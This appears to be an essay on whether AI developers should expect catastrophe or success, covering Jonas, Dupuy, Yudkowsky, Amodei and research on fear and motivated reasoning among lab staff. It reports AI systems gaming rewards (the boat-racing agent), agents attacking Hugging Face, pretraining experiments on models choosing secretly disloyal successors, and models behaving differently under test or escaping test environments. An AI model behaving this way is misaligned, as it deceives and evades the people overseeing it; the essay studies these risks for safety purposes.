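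## Is it wiser to expect the worst or to expect success?

An AI developer can expect success and still plan for failure. A forecast is a judgement of how likely something is, while a planning assumption is what people prepare for, and it can be far worse than their forecast. Engineers design a bridge for a worse storm than any on record, even though they expect the bridge to survive. Similarly, employees who write down in advance what would make them leave are preparing for something they may not expect to happen. Tone is a separate choice that depends on the audience. Engineers don't dwell on how a bridge might collapse at its opening ceremony, and an AI developer can likewise sound hopeful or worried without changing the forecast or the plan.

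The same forecast can sound hopeful or frightening, depending on how it is stated. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of a very bad outcome is also a 75% chance of avoiding one. Amodei (2026) says in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

A developer makes a mistake when it changes its forecast to suit its plan or its audience. If it raises its estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 50% because extinction would be so terrible, it counts the stakes twice, since an expected-value calculation already includes them. If it lowers the estimate to 1% to avoid frightening recruits, they can't judge whether to take the job.

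### Jonas's priority for bad forecasts

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the classic argument for planning around the worst in his 1979 book on responsibility in a technological age. He called his method the "heuristics of fear". According to Philopedia's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the method gives worst cases more weight than hoped-for benefits when a technology could cause catastrophe, but this does not mean panicking.

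Jonas gave several reasons for giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones. Evolution changes living things in small steps, so life can survive many mistakes, but modern technology takes huge steps and may leave no time to correct mistakes. Technology also gathers momentum, so people are freest to change course at the start. He also argued that nobody is entitled to gamble with humanity's existence, except when the gamble is needed to prevent something equally bad. For example, a statesman may risk a nation's future to save it from destruction, but not to make a prosperous nation richer.

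By Jonas's reasoning, no amount of new medicine or wealth could justify a real chance of extinction, but his exception might allow an AI developer to take that chance to stop a more reckless one from causing the same catastrophe. A developer that accepts his rule therefore has to show that its own work lowers the risk.

Jonas even considered whether leaders might need a "noble lie" to halt an ecological crisis. If an AI company exaggerated the danger for a good cause, anyone who found out would discount its honest warnings too.

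### Treating the catastrophe as certain

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who builds on Jonas, thinks people often fail to prevent disasters because they don't believe what they know. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he quotes Henri Bergson, who said war with Germany had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible" until it began in August 1914. He also cites a researcher who found that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. If that is right, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence could make the danger harder to believe in.

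Dupuy's remedy is to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and look back at the present as if the catastrophe had already happened. People usually picture the future as a branching tree, in which prevention means taking a better branch. The bad branch is then only something that might have happened, so it is easy to ignore. Dupuy replaces the tree with a loop, in which people's picture of the future changes their actions, and their actions produce that future.

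Jean-Pierre Dupuy takes French economic planning under Pierre Massé as his model. The planners consulted widely and drew up a picture of the future that was attractive enough for people to want and believable enough for them to act on. Those actions helped make the picture true. But if a frightening picture persuades people to act, the catastrophe doesn't happen and the picture turns out to be false.

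Dupuy tries to escape this paradox by adding "barring an accident". The catastrophe is still part of the future, as an accident with a very small probability, ε, and the fear of it keeps people careful. He claims deterrence works with probability 1 − ε, but only because ε is greater than zero. The idea makes most sense for nuclear deterrence, where a small chance that a crisis escalates out of control may stop governments from starting one.

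A developer can avoid the paradox without a new theory of time by warning that a catastrophe is likely *unless* it takes certain steps. That warning is still true if it takes them and nothing happens. Dupuy knows this, though he thinks such warnings don't make the danger real enough to people. But treating the catastrophe as literally certain is a bad basis for decisions, because it makes every safety measure look pointless. It works better as an exercise such as a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. A developer could do this before every launch and still think failure unlikely.

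People whose warnings prevent a disaster rarely get credit for them. Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* retells a parable by Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of having his warnings of a flood ignored, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that they are the dead he is mourning. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false." Jonas thought it would be deeply unjust to mock alarmists after a disaster failed to happen, because "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

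Programmers spent years repairing computers that could not handle the year 2000. When little went wrong on 1 January, many people mocked them and decided that the danger had been invented. A successful warning and a false alarm look alike afterwards, so an AI company that wants credit for preventing a catastrophe needs evidence collected along the way, such as a record of dangerous behaviour that its tests caught before release.

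### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about superintelligence for about two decades, published an essay known as "Death with Dignity". The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but he did believe that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment in time. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* quotes his suggestion that people think of their work as "helping humanity die with dignity".

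Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the chance of survival is 0.001%, doubling it leaves it near zero, and someone who looks only at the percentage may give up. But on a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the odds is an equal step. Ten doublings take the chance from 0.001% to about 1%, and ten more take it to about 91%. Work that seems to achieve nothing may therefore be an early part of a successful effort.

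The dignity scale is a poor guide to how much good each step does. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% saves about 82,000 lives in expectation, while raising it from 50% to about 67% saves about 1.4 billion. Both steps earn the same dignity because both double the odds, but someone who could do either should do the second.

Yudkowsky argues mainly against plans that rely on good luck. People in a desperate position are tempted to assume whatever their plan requires, because everyone is dead anyway if the assumption is false. Making one such assumption might be reasonable. But if a plan works only if alignment turns out to be easy, rivals slow down and governments act in time, and each of these has an independent 20% chance, the plan has a 0.8% chance of working. Yudkowsky accepts that good surprises happen, but says they are seldom the particular ones people were counting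 on. He wants people to keep an accurate view of their position so that they can use whatever luck they get.

This is good advice for frontier developers, even if they are far less pessimistic. A developer that hopes AI systems will align their successors should also plan for the case where they can't.

Some people who were willing to accept Yudkowsky's forecast disliked his tone. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* assumes for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival, but calls his framing "demotivating and depressing". In a card game, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game, and the player may as well play as if they will come. This makes sense for a player who can count the cards, but AI developers can't count their outs, so they could easily end up assuming they will get lucky, which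 Yudkowsky warns against.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* rejects the forecast and argues that it would do great damage if many people in the field adopted it. The critic adds that the essay contained few substantial arguments and that people took it seriously largely because of who wrote it. This complaint about the forecast is fair, but the advice against relying on several hopeful assumptions at once is sound whether the risk is 10% or 99%.

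### Something to fight for

Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He argues that it is false by disputing the old claim that an AI system trained to pursue many different goals will learn to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them, and will eventually take power from people. He thinks pessimists mistake this vague argument for a proof. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from.

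He still thinks a model could become dangerous in ways nobody predicted, for instance by developing a paranoid or violent personality. So his argument is effective against the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

Amodei also blames alarmists for a political backlash. He thinks some of the least sensible voices dominated in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. By 2025 and 2026, he says, AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions. In January he wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. Eight months later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he called for slowing AI down. He was following his own advice to wait for evidence, but the people who had asked for a six-month pause in 2023 could reply that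 governments lost three years they might have used to prepare.

Dario Amodei thinks people also need something inspiring to fight for, which neither accelerationists nor safety advocates had given them. He tried to offer one in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, defeat most diseases and help poor countries catch up with rich ones. Such a vision can support either caution or haste, because the better the future could be, the greater the loss from extinction or delay.

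The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen draws only the second conclusion. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. He also lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he regards as enemies. Delay can lead to deaths, and Bostrom includes them in his calculations, but Andreessen leaves out the deaths that AI might cause. The record of solved problems is also less reassuring than he suggests, because those problems left enough people alive to solve them.

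Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, said on the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026 that well-respected people had done a lot of damage by telling doom stories about AI. He said these stories scare people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Nvidia profits from almost all AI investment, but his claim could still be true.

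### Clark's optimism and fear

Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, tried to combine optimism with "appropriate fear" in a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley and published in *Import AI 431*. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature".

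Clark is optimistic that AI will become far more capable, which is not necessarily good news, and also that people can align it. His fear comes partly from an experiment he and Amodei described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. An AI system learning a boat-racing video game never finished the race, because it found that it could score more by circling back to the same target, hitting walls and catching fire on each lap. Clark thinks developers face the same problem when they train a language model to be helpful. He also saw AI systems starting to help design their successors.

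He wanted developers to tell far more people what worried them and to listen to other people's worries in return. He urged the public to force companies, including his own, to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

The day after Clark published the speech, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks had left the post by August 2026 but was still making the accusation (Fortune, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's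 Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

Sacks's charge doesn't rebut Clark's argument about the danger. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls the charge a convenient line for accelerationists. But the exchange shows how little control speakers have over who hears them. Clark talked about fairy tales and creatures to a sympathetic audience, and a hostile reader saw a campaign to frighten people. Three months later, Amodei warned against language that recalls science fiction, a warning that could apply to parts of his co-founder's speech.

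Clark has since tried to imagine a good outcome in more detail. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) includes a short story about a positive "singularity", a period when AI advances too fast for anyone to predict what follows.

### Can predicting doom bring it about?

A prediction can fulfil itself only by changing what people do, and even then it may come only partly true. Suppose that 1,000 safety researchers contribute equally to lowering the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. If 100 of them quit in despair, the risk would rise to 21%, so their pessimism would make catastrophe more likely but still far from inevitable. Some people also work harder when they are frightened, and researchers who think alignment is easy may quit too, because they don't think they are needed.

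Pessimism about rivals is probably more dangerous than pessimism about AI. In the two-company game, if a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, each company should slow down only if it thinks the other probably will too. If both see a 40% chance that the other will slow down, both race. If both see a 60% chance, both slow down. Each company's expectation comes true in both cases, even though the technology and the fear of catastrophe haven't changed.

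In that game, greater fear of catastrophe makes a company more willing to slow down. But a warning about AI can provoke a race if it also convinces people that someone worse is about to build it, as happened with the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers who want a slowdown therefore have a reason to be publicly hopeful about their rivals, much as the French planners were about the economy. Amodei and Altman gave each other some reason to expect restraint when they both called for pacing in September 2026. That expectation has to be credible, though, and Google's four new models in seven weeks made it less so.

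There is little evidence for Huang's claim that warnings have reduced investment in safety. Bengio's warnings did not stop governments from funding LawZero. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved resources towards safety in 2026, though accidents may have influenced them more than warnings did. Warnings don't seem to have deterred investment in AI as a whole either. Clark said in 2025 that frontier developers had spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure that year, and he expected them to spend hundreds of billions the next.

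Amodei's worry about a backlash is more plausible, because politicians may reject sensible safety rules that they associate with cranks. But Sacks attacked a speech that asked mainly for honesty, listening and published data, so moderate proposals can provoke a backlash too.

### Do models learn to misbehave from stories about AI?

Language models learn from text that includes many stories in which AI turns against people. Amodei worries that these stories could lead models to expect that they will rebel too. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

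In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training four versions of a small language model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced most text about AI, about 9% of the total, with other material. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

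The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with a choice of two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers drew the other 1,503 questions from textbooks and wrote no documents to match them. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

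| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. The bad examples raised the rate by six points on the matching questions and made no difference on the others. A model that picked answers at random would score 50%, so the 51% could reflect confusion rather than a learned tendency to misbehave, but guessing can't explain the 9% and 6%. Removing text about AI also helped, which suggests ordinary web text does teach models some bad behavior.

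Companies train models further before release to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this and then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model initially trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one initially trained only on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model initially trained on the bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that further training may correct bad behaviour more easily when the initial training included many examples of it. But some other methods, which added the bad examples later in the initial training, did cause lasting harm.

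The good examples worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the initial training. But they lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, and they didn't prevent a related problem, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of unsafe material starts to misbehave more broadly.

These results come from multiple-choice questions put to models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the largest commercial models have. The researchers could afford to train each version only once. They also left out several kinds of training that frontier companies now use, so the effect might be weaker in a commercial model.

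Even if the effect is just as strong in frontier models, critics have no reason to keep quiet about the danger. The researchers needed about 7 million invented documents to get the six-point rise, so one more worried essay would hardly matter. Many of the good examples also discussed the danger openly, by showing an AI system that considered a harmful action and rejected it. Developers choose their models' training text, so a company that fears self-fulfilling misalignment can add good examples, which is much easier than persuading novelists and critics to write more optimistically about AI.

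### When confidence removes the precautions

Expecting success can also make failure more likely. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Earlier shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals, and managers took this as evidence that the damage was tolerable. AI developers could make the same mistake about models that have often misbehaved without doing serious harm. OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then fixing their problems, which Robinson criticised when he resigned, works only as long as the failures are small enough to survive.

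Suppose that safeguards would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, and that a developer will pay for them only if it expects the risk to be above 10%. If it forecasts 5%, it doesn't pay for the safeguards and the risk is 20%. If it forecasts 20%, it pays for them and the risk is 5%. Acting on either forecast makes it wrong, so Dupuy's paradox applies to hopeful forecasts as well as to prophecies of doom, though the optimist's mistake is more dangerous.

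The developer can avoid the problem by stating both figures, 5% with the safeguards and 20% without. Amodei's claim that humanity's odds are good similarly assumes that people act decisively and carefully, but readers can easily forget that condition. A company should say which precautions its forecast depends on and revise the forecast when it drops one. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, a month after Amodei published his essay. If he had been counting on that pledge, he should have thought the odds were worse in March than in January and could have said by how much.

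## What does the fear of catastrophe do to the people doing the work?

Precautions depend on staff who think the technology they work on could kill them. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he told Time that a kind of fatalism kept other worried people in their jobs. In a passage that Bengio quotes in his open letter, Coxon describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation". He says his colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control".

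Coxon was explaining the attitude of people who had chosen differently from him, and some of them would call it realism. An engineer who can't stop the race might do the most good by repairing a monitoring system. Fatalism becomes a mistake when people stop checking whether they could do more. Many staff evidently had not given up, since a 28 July copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list includes 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. But 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, although the statement asked the government only to help develop ways of slowing down.

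Bengio, by contrast, writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer reconcile these beliefs with how fast the technology was advancing. His account is a recollection, but it is more credible because it doesn't flatter him.

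Very little systematic evidence shows how fear affects staff at frontier companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development, but this measures their views on policy rather than how fear affects them. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the industry, has invited staff at six companies to take an anonymous survey about how their employers manage risk, and has promised a report. Interviews with people who have resigned leave out those who are content to stay.

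Dread is at least compatible with hard work. When the journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023, he found that "dread was a dominant theme" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He felt like a restaurant critic whose hosts would talk only about food poisoning. Three years later, Anthropic had some of the most capable models in the world. Its staff might still misjudge the danger, in several ways that psychologists have studied.

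### Believing what you need to believe

People engaged in motivated reasoning usually hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva for an enzyme with a strip of ordinary paper that never changed colour. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. An AI company could make the same mistake by rerunning every safety test its model fails and accepting the ones it passes without rechecking them.

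Having a side to defend can bias people even when they earn money for accuracy. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the evidence from a real lawsuit over a road accident and asked each person to guess the judge's award. Those playing the injured plaintiff guessed about $18,600 more than those playing the defendant. When people learned their side only after reading the evidence, the gap fell to about $6,900. Much of the bias therefore came from how people read the evidence, and learning about a conflict of interest afterwards would not have removed it.

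These findings probably carry over to well-paid experts. Expertise helps people find flaws in an argument, but it also helps them defend the conclusion they prefer. Babcock and other colleagues later found a similar bias among real negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards.

Frontier companies sometimes rely on their employees' judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, because it could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. The model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Those 16 people may have known the model better than any outsider, but a different answer could have meant delay and extra work for their employer.

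Money is only one possible source of bias. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before his shares would have vested and said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a good reason to believe he was sincere. But Bengio, by his own account, deceived himself to keep doing work he loved, so a researcher with no shares could still have reason to underestimate the danger.

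People can also be biased toward overestimating the danger. Someone who has given up a fortune over it will not want to learn that it was small, and Bengio now runs a nonprofit whose funding depends on people taking the danger seriously. Arguments from people in these positions deserve the same scrutiny as a company's.

### Do frightening messages work?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles on "fear appeals", messages that try to persuade people by describing a danger. The articles covered 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

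| Comparison | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Message says that people can act, or that acting will help | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Message does not | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Message recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Message recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Very frightening message compared with a moderately frightening one | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

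An effect of 0.29 means the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. When the message also said that people could do something effective, the figure was about 67%. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2015) that the effect was small and that training people in the skills they need would probably work better in most situations.

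The difference between 0.43 and 0.21 comes from comparing separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. A few experiments tested the point directly. In Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella's experiment on smoking, the frightening message had no effect (−0.01) when the accompanying advice did little to convince smokers they could quit, and a large effect (0.81) when the advice did more to convince them. Other experiments found little difference, so the extra statement probably helps on average but not every time.

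Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired, but most of the studies they reviewed concerned health, and more than half the samples were university students. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, whereas one engineer's extra effort barely changes that engineer's own chance of surviving a catastrophe. AI researchers have also usually heard the frightening part already. If very frightening messages persuade people no better than moderately frightening ones, another speech about extinction will probably add little. But that comparison used only 21 samples, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

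Coxon's fatalistic colleagues resemble people who have received the warning without advice on how to respond. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon left the public in much the same position because he had not answered the essential question of what anyone was supposed to do. He had suggested a slowdown, but that gave ordinary readers nothing to do themselves.

### Sharing a warning and acting on it

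Fear can have opposite effects on easy and difficult actions. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven methods of encouraging action on climate change, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One method was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

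The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most, by 12.1%. The researchers also invited everyone to check up to eight tedious pages of numbers, and each completed page paid for planting a real tree. None of the eleven approaches led people to plant more trees than the control group, and the gloomy message led them to plant fewer. It also reduced support for climate policies among people who started out doubtful about climate change.

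Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting a few trees seem futile. A simpler explanation is that people had limited time, since the planting task came last and the approaches that reduced planting also took the longest. When the researchers adjusted for the time each approach took, some of the reductions remained and five other approaches appeared to increase planting.

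Research on vaccination campaigns shows a similar gap between what people say and what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages affected attitudes more than intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference.

Unlike a volunteer finishing an online survey, an AI researcher has the skills and months of time to act. But posting about extinction is much easier than spending a month repairing a test environment, so a company that wants to know whether fear is making its staff more careful should count repairs rather than alarming messages.

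### Imagining failure and imagining success

Some people work better when they expect things to go badly. Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor called this strategy "defensive pessimism" in *Defensive Pessimism* (1986). Defensive pessimists have usually done well before, but they set low expectations and imagine what could go wrong so that they can prepare. Norem and Cantor gave puzzles to undergraduates who were either defensive pessimists or optimists, and told some in each group to expect to do well. The defensive pessimists who were told this did worse than those who weren't, apparently because the encouragement interrupted their preparation.

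Defensive pessimism may be tiring over several years. When Cantor and Norem followed university students for longer, the defensive pessimists at first got grades as good as the optimists', but by their third year they were doing less well and reporting more stress. These were small studies of students facing puzzles and exams, where preparation clearly helps. A safety researcher who imagines how a test could fail is in a similar position, but one who lies awake imagining extinction has nothing to prepare.

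Imagining success can reduce effort. Gabriele Oettingen and Thomas Wadden studied 25 obese women in a weight-loss programme in 1991. A year later, the women who had expected to succeed had lost about 12 kg more than those who had doubted they would. But the women with the rosiest daydreams about being slim had lost about 11 kg less than those with more negative daydreams. Oettingen and Doris Mayer found the same pattern among 83 students looking for work. The students with the rosiest fantasies applied for fewer jobs, and two years later they had received fewer offers and earned less.

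People who daydream may differ from others in ways that also affect their success. Heather Kappes and Oettingen therefore randomly assigned people to imagine an ideal future or to think about it more critically. Imagining the ideal future lowered people's energy, which the researchers measured partly through blood pressure. They suggest that enjoying imagined success makes people feel they have less work left.

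Oettingen's remedy is to imagine the desired future, then the main obstacle to it, and plan what to do when that obstacle appears. A 2021 review of 24 results from such exercises found an average benefit of about 0.34 standard deviations. Amodei's vision of AI curing most diseases could therefore motivate staff better if a discussion of what could prevent it came right after. But thinking about obstacles makes people try less hard when they consider success unlikely. The exercise might therefore lead researchers who already think alignment is hopeless to give up sooner, unless they get a smaller problem they can solve.

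### How people excuse harmful work

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how ordinary people do harm without feeling guilty, and summarised his theory in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). He thought that people normally hold back because they would condemn themselves afterwards, but that they can switch this self-condemnation off in eight ways. Six of them fit AI development easily:

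| Mechanism | How it works | Possible example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral justification | The work serves a higher purpose | "The world is safer if a careful company is in front" |
| Euphemistic labelling | Mild words hide the harm | Saying "safety challenges" when you mean that everyone could die |
| Advantageous comparison | Somebody else is worse | "At least our agents never attacked Hugging Face" |
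| Displacement of responsibility | Someone in authority is responsible | "The government could stop us if it wanted to" |
| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people take part that nobody feels responsible | "I only speed up the data pipeline" |
| Distortion of consequences | The harm seems small or distant | Bengio's old belief that somebody would solve the problem in time |

According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote in a post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This may be euphemism, though they may only want people to take them seriously. Even so, someone who always describes the danger mildly in public may find it easier to forget their more fearful view at work.

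Bandura's remaining two mechanisms are seeing victims as less than human and blaming them for their own suffering. Neither fits developers well, because the potential victims include their own children.

Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo tested the theory on 246 staff at three American prisons that carried out executions. Members of the execution teams were the most likely to justify the death penalty, deny personal responsibility and dehumanise the prisoners. Staff who comforted the prisoners and the victims' families were the least likely, even compared with guards who took no part. The study can't show whether the job changed people's thinking or attracted people who already thought that way.

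If the pattern carries over, capability researchers will make more excuses than safety researchers. But safety staff can tell themselves that their work reduces the harm, an excuse that the prison staff who offered comfort didn't have. This excuse may be true. Bandura's list describes how people silence their consciences, but an argument on it can still be correct. Anthropic, for example, may be safer than its rivals. An employee can test such an argument by asking whether they would find it as convincing from a rival.

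### Organisations that expect failure

In some jobs, people think about disaster all day without becoming fatalistic. In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and called them high-reliability organisations because they had far fewer serious accidents than their dangers would suggest. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe say such organisations share a "preoccupation with failure". Their staff treat small errors as signs of larger problems, report near misses, and let whoever knows most about an emergency take charge of it, whatever their rank.

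Weick and Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to land bases while the crew searched. The next day the commander praised the sailor at a formal ceremony for reporting the loss.

The sailor's case differs from dread mainly because the sailor had a specific danger to look for and could act on it. Reporting it took a minute, and other people were ready to respond. On an ordinary day, a developer who dreads superintelligence has no such danger to look for or report. In Robinson's example from OpenAI, the alarm worked but the response took hours.

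Managers also have to make it safe to report errors. When Amy Edmondson studied hospital wards in the 1990s, she found that better-led teams reported *more* medication errors, probably because their nurses were less afraid to mention them. An AI company that celebrates a quarter with no reported incidents may be rewarding employees for keeping quiet about problems.

High reliability may not be easy to copy. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records and did not compare them with similar ones that failed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear forces, which also seemed to have an excellent record, and found a series of dangerous near misses that officials had played down or failed to learn from.

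AI development is also less repetitive than carrier operations. A carrier's crew lands so many planes that it quickly learns what a normal landing looks like, but every new frontier model may behave in ways nobody has seen before. The habits of reporting and stopping should carry over well to engineers who run test environments, but they can't replace experience with superintelligence, which nobody has yet.

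### Fear, mission and shortcuts

Fear of catastrophe draws people into the work. It led Anthropic's founders to start a company and Bengio to change the direction of his research. The Algorithmic Bridge describes two groups of AI company staff, those who believe AI will kill everyone unless they work on it and those who believe it will save everyone because they do. Both groups have a reason to work hard, and both are apt to think their company can't do without them.

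Experiments on paid workers suggest that a good cause can improve work or worsen it. In *Corporate Philanthropy and Productivity* (2015), Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos found that online workers' output rose by about 13% on average when their work was linked to a charitable donation. But John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 online workers for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017) and found that telling workers about their employer's charitable giving increased the number who shirked their main task by 24%. They think the good deed made some workers feel entitled to behave worse, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

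A 2015 review of 91 studies found that moral licensing had an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Later researchers argued that journals had published too few studies that found no effect, and that the true effect may be much smaller or even zero. Most of the studies were also brief experiments with students or temporary workers. Career researchers care more about their work than these participants did, but they also have far more freedom to decide which checks matter.

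Someone at a frontier company might skip a review on a Friday night so that a careful company can release its model before a careless one. This shortcut is unlikely to look like shirking, and the person who takes it may be the most frightened and hardest-working member of the team. Zarkesh's complaint that good intentions made compromises easier at Anthropic is consistent with this, though nobody has measured how often it happens.

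The evidence that fear attracts dedicated people to AI companies seems stronger to me than the evidence that a mission makes them careless. But dedicated people work hard on whatever their managers give them, including the next model. So fear's effect on safety depends a great deal on how managers assign the work.

### What a manager could do

The research on fear appeals and the habits of high-reliability organisations both suggest pairing each danger with a task, and with someone who has the authority to stop work. For example:

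| Danger | Task | When to stop | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent escapes from its test environment | Try to break out of each environment before using it | Any unexplained connection to the outside | The engineer on duty |
| A model behaves well only when it suspects a test | Compare its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use | A gap larger than a limit set in advance | The head of evaluations |
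| AI writes research code faster than people can check it | Count the changes that nobody has reviewed | A backlog larger than a limit set in advance | Any member of the safety team |

The engineer on duty must be able to stop a training run at three in the morning without phoning an executive. People who suffer for a false alarm will hesitate when the danger is real, so the manager should thank anyone who stops work over a false alarm, as the *Carl Vinson*'s commander thanked the sailor. The manager should also publish how long each stop took.

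Babcock's experiment is another reason to set the limits in advance and to let people with no stake in the launch judge the results. If the team repeats tests that a model failed, it should also repeat a similar number that the model passed. When a company must rely on its employees' opinions, as Anthropic did with 16 of its staff, it could collect their answers anonymously and put the same questions to outsiders with access to the model.

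Managers shouldn't tell worried staff to cheer up. A team could instead hold a premortem before each launch and make someone responsible for each possible failure it identifies. People whose job is to think about disaster all year may also need regular spells of other work, given the strain that Cantor and Norem found among defensive pessimists.

No task a manager can assign yet would adequately address some dangers, such as misaligned superintelligence. A manager who hands out small jobs as if they added up to a plan would give staff false reassurance. It would be more honest to say which research might lead to a plan, and which model the company will not train until it has one.
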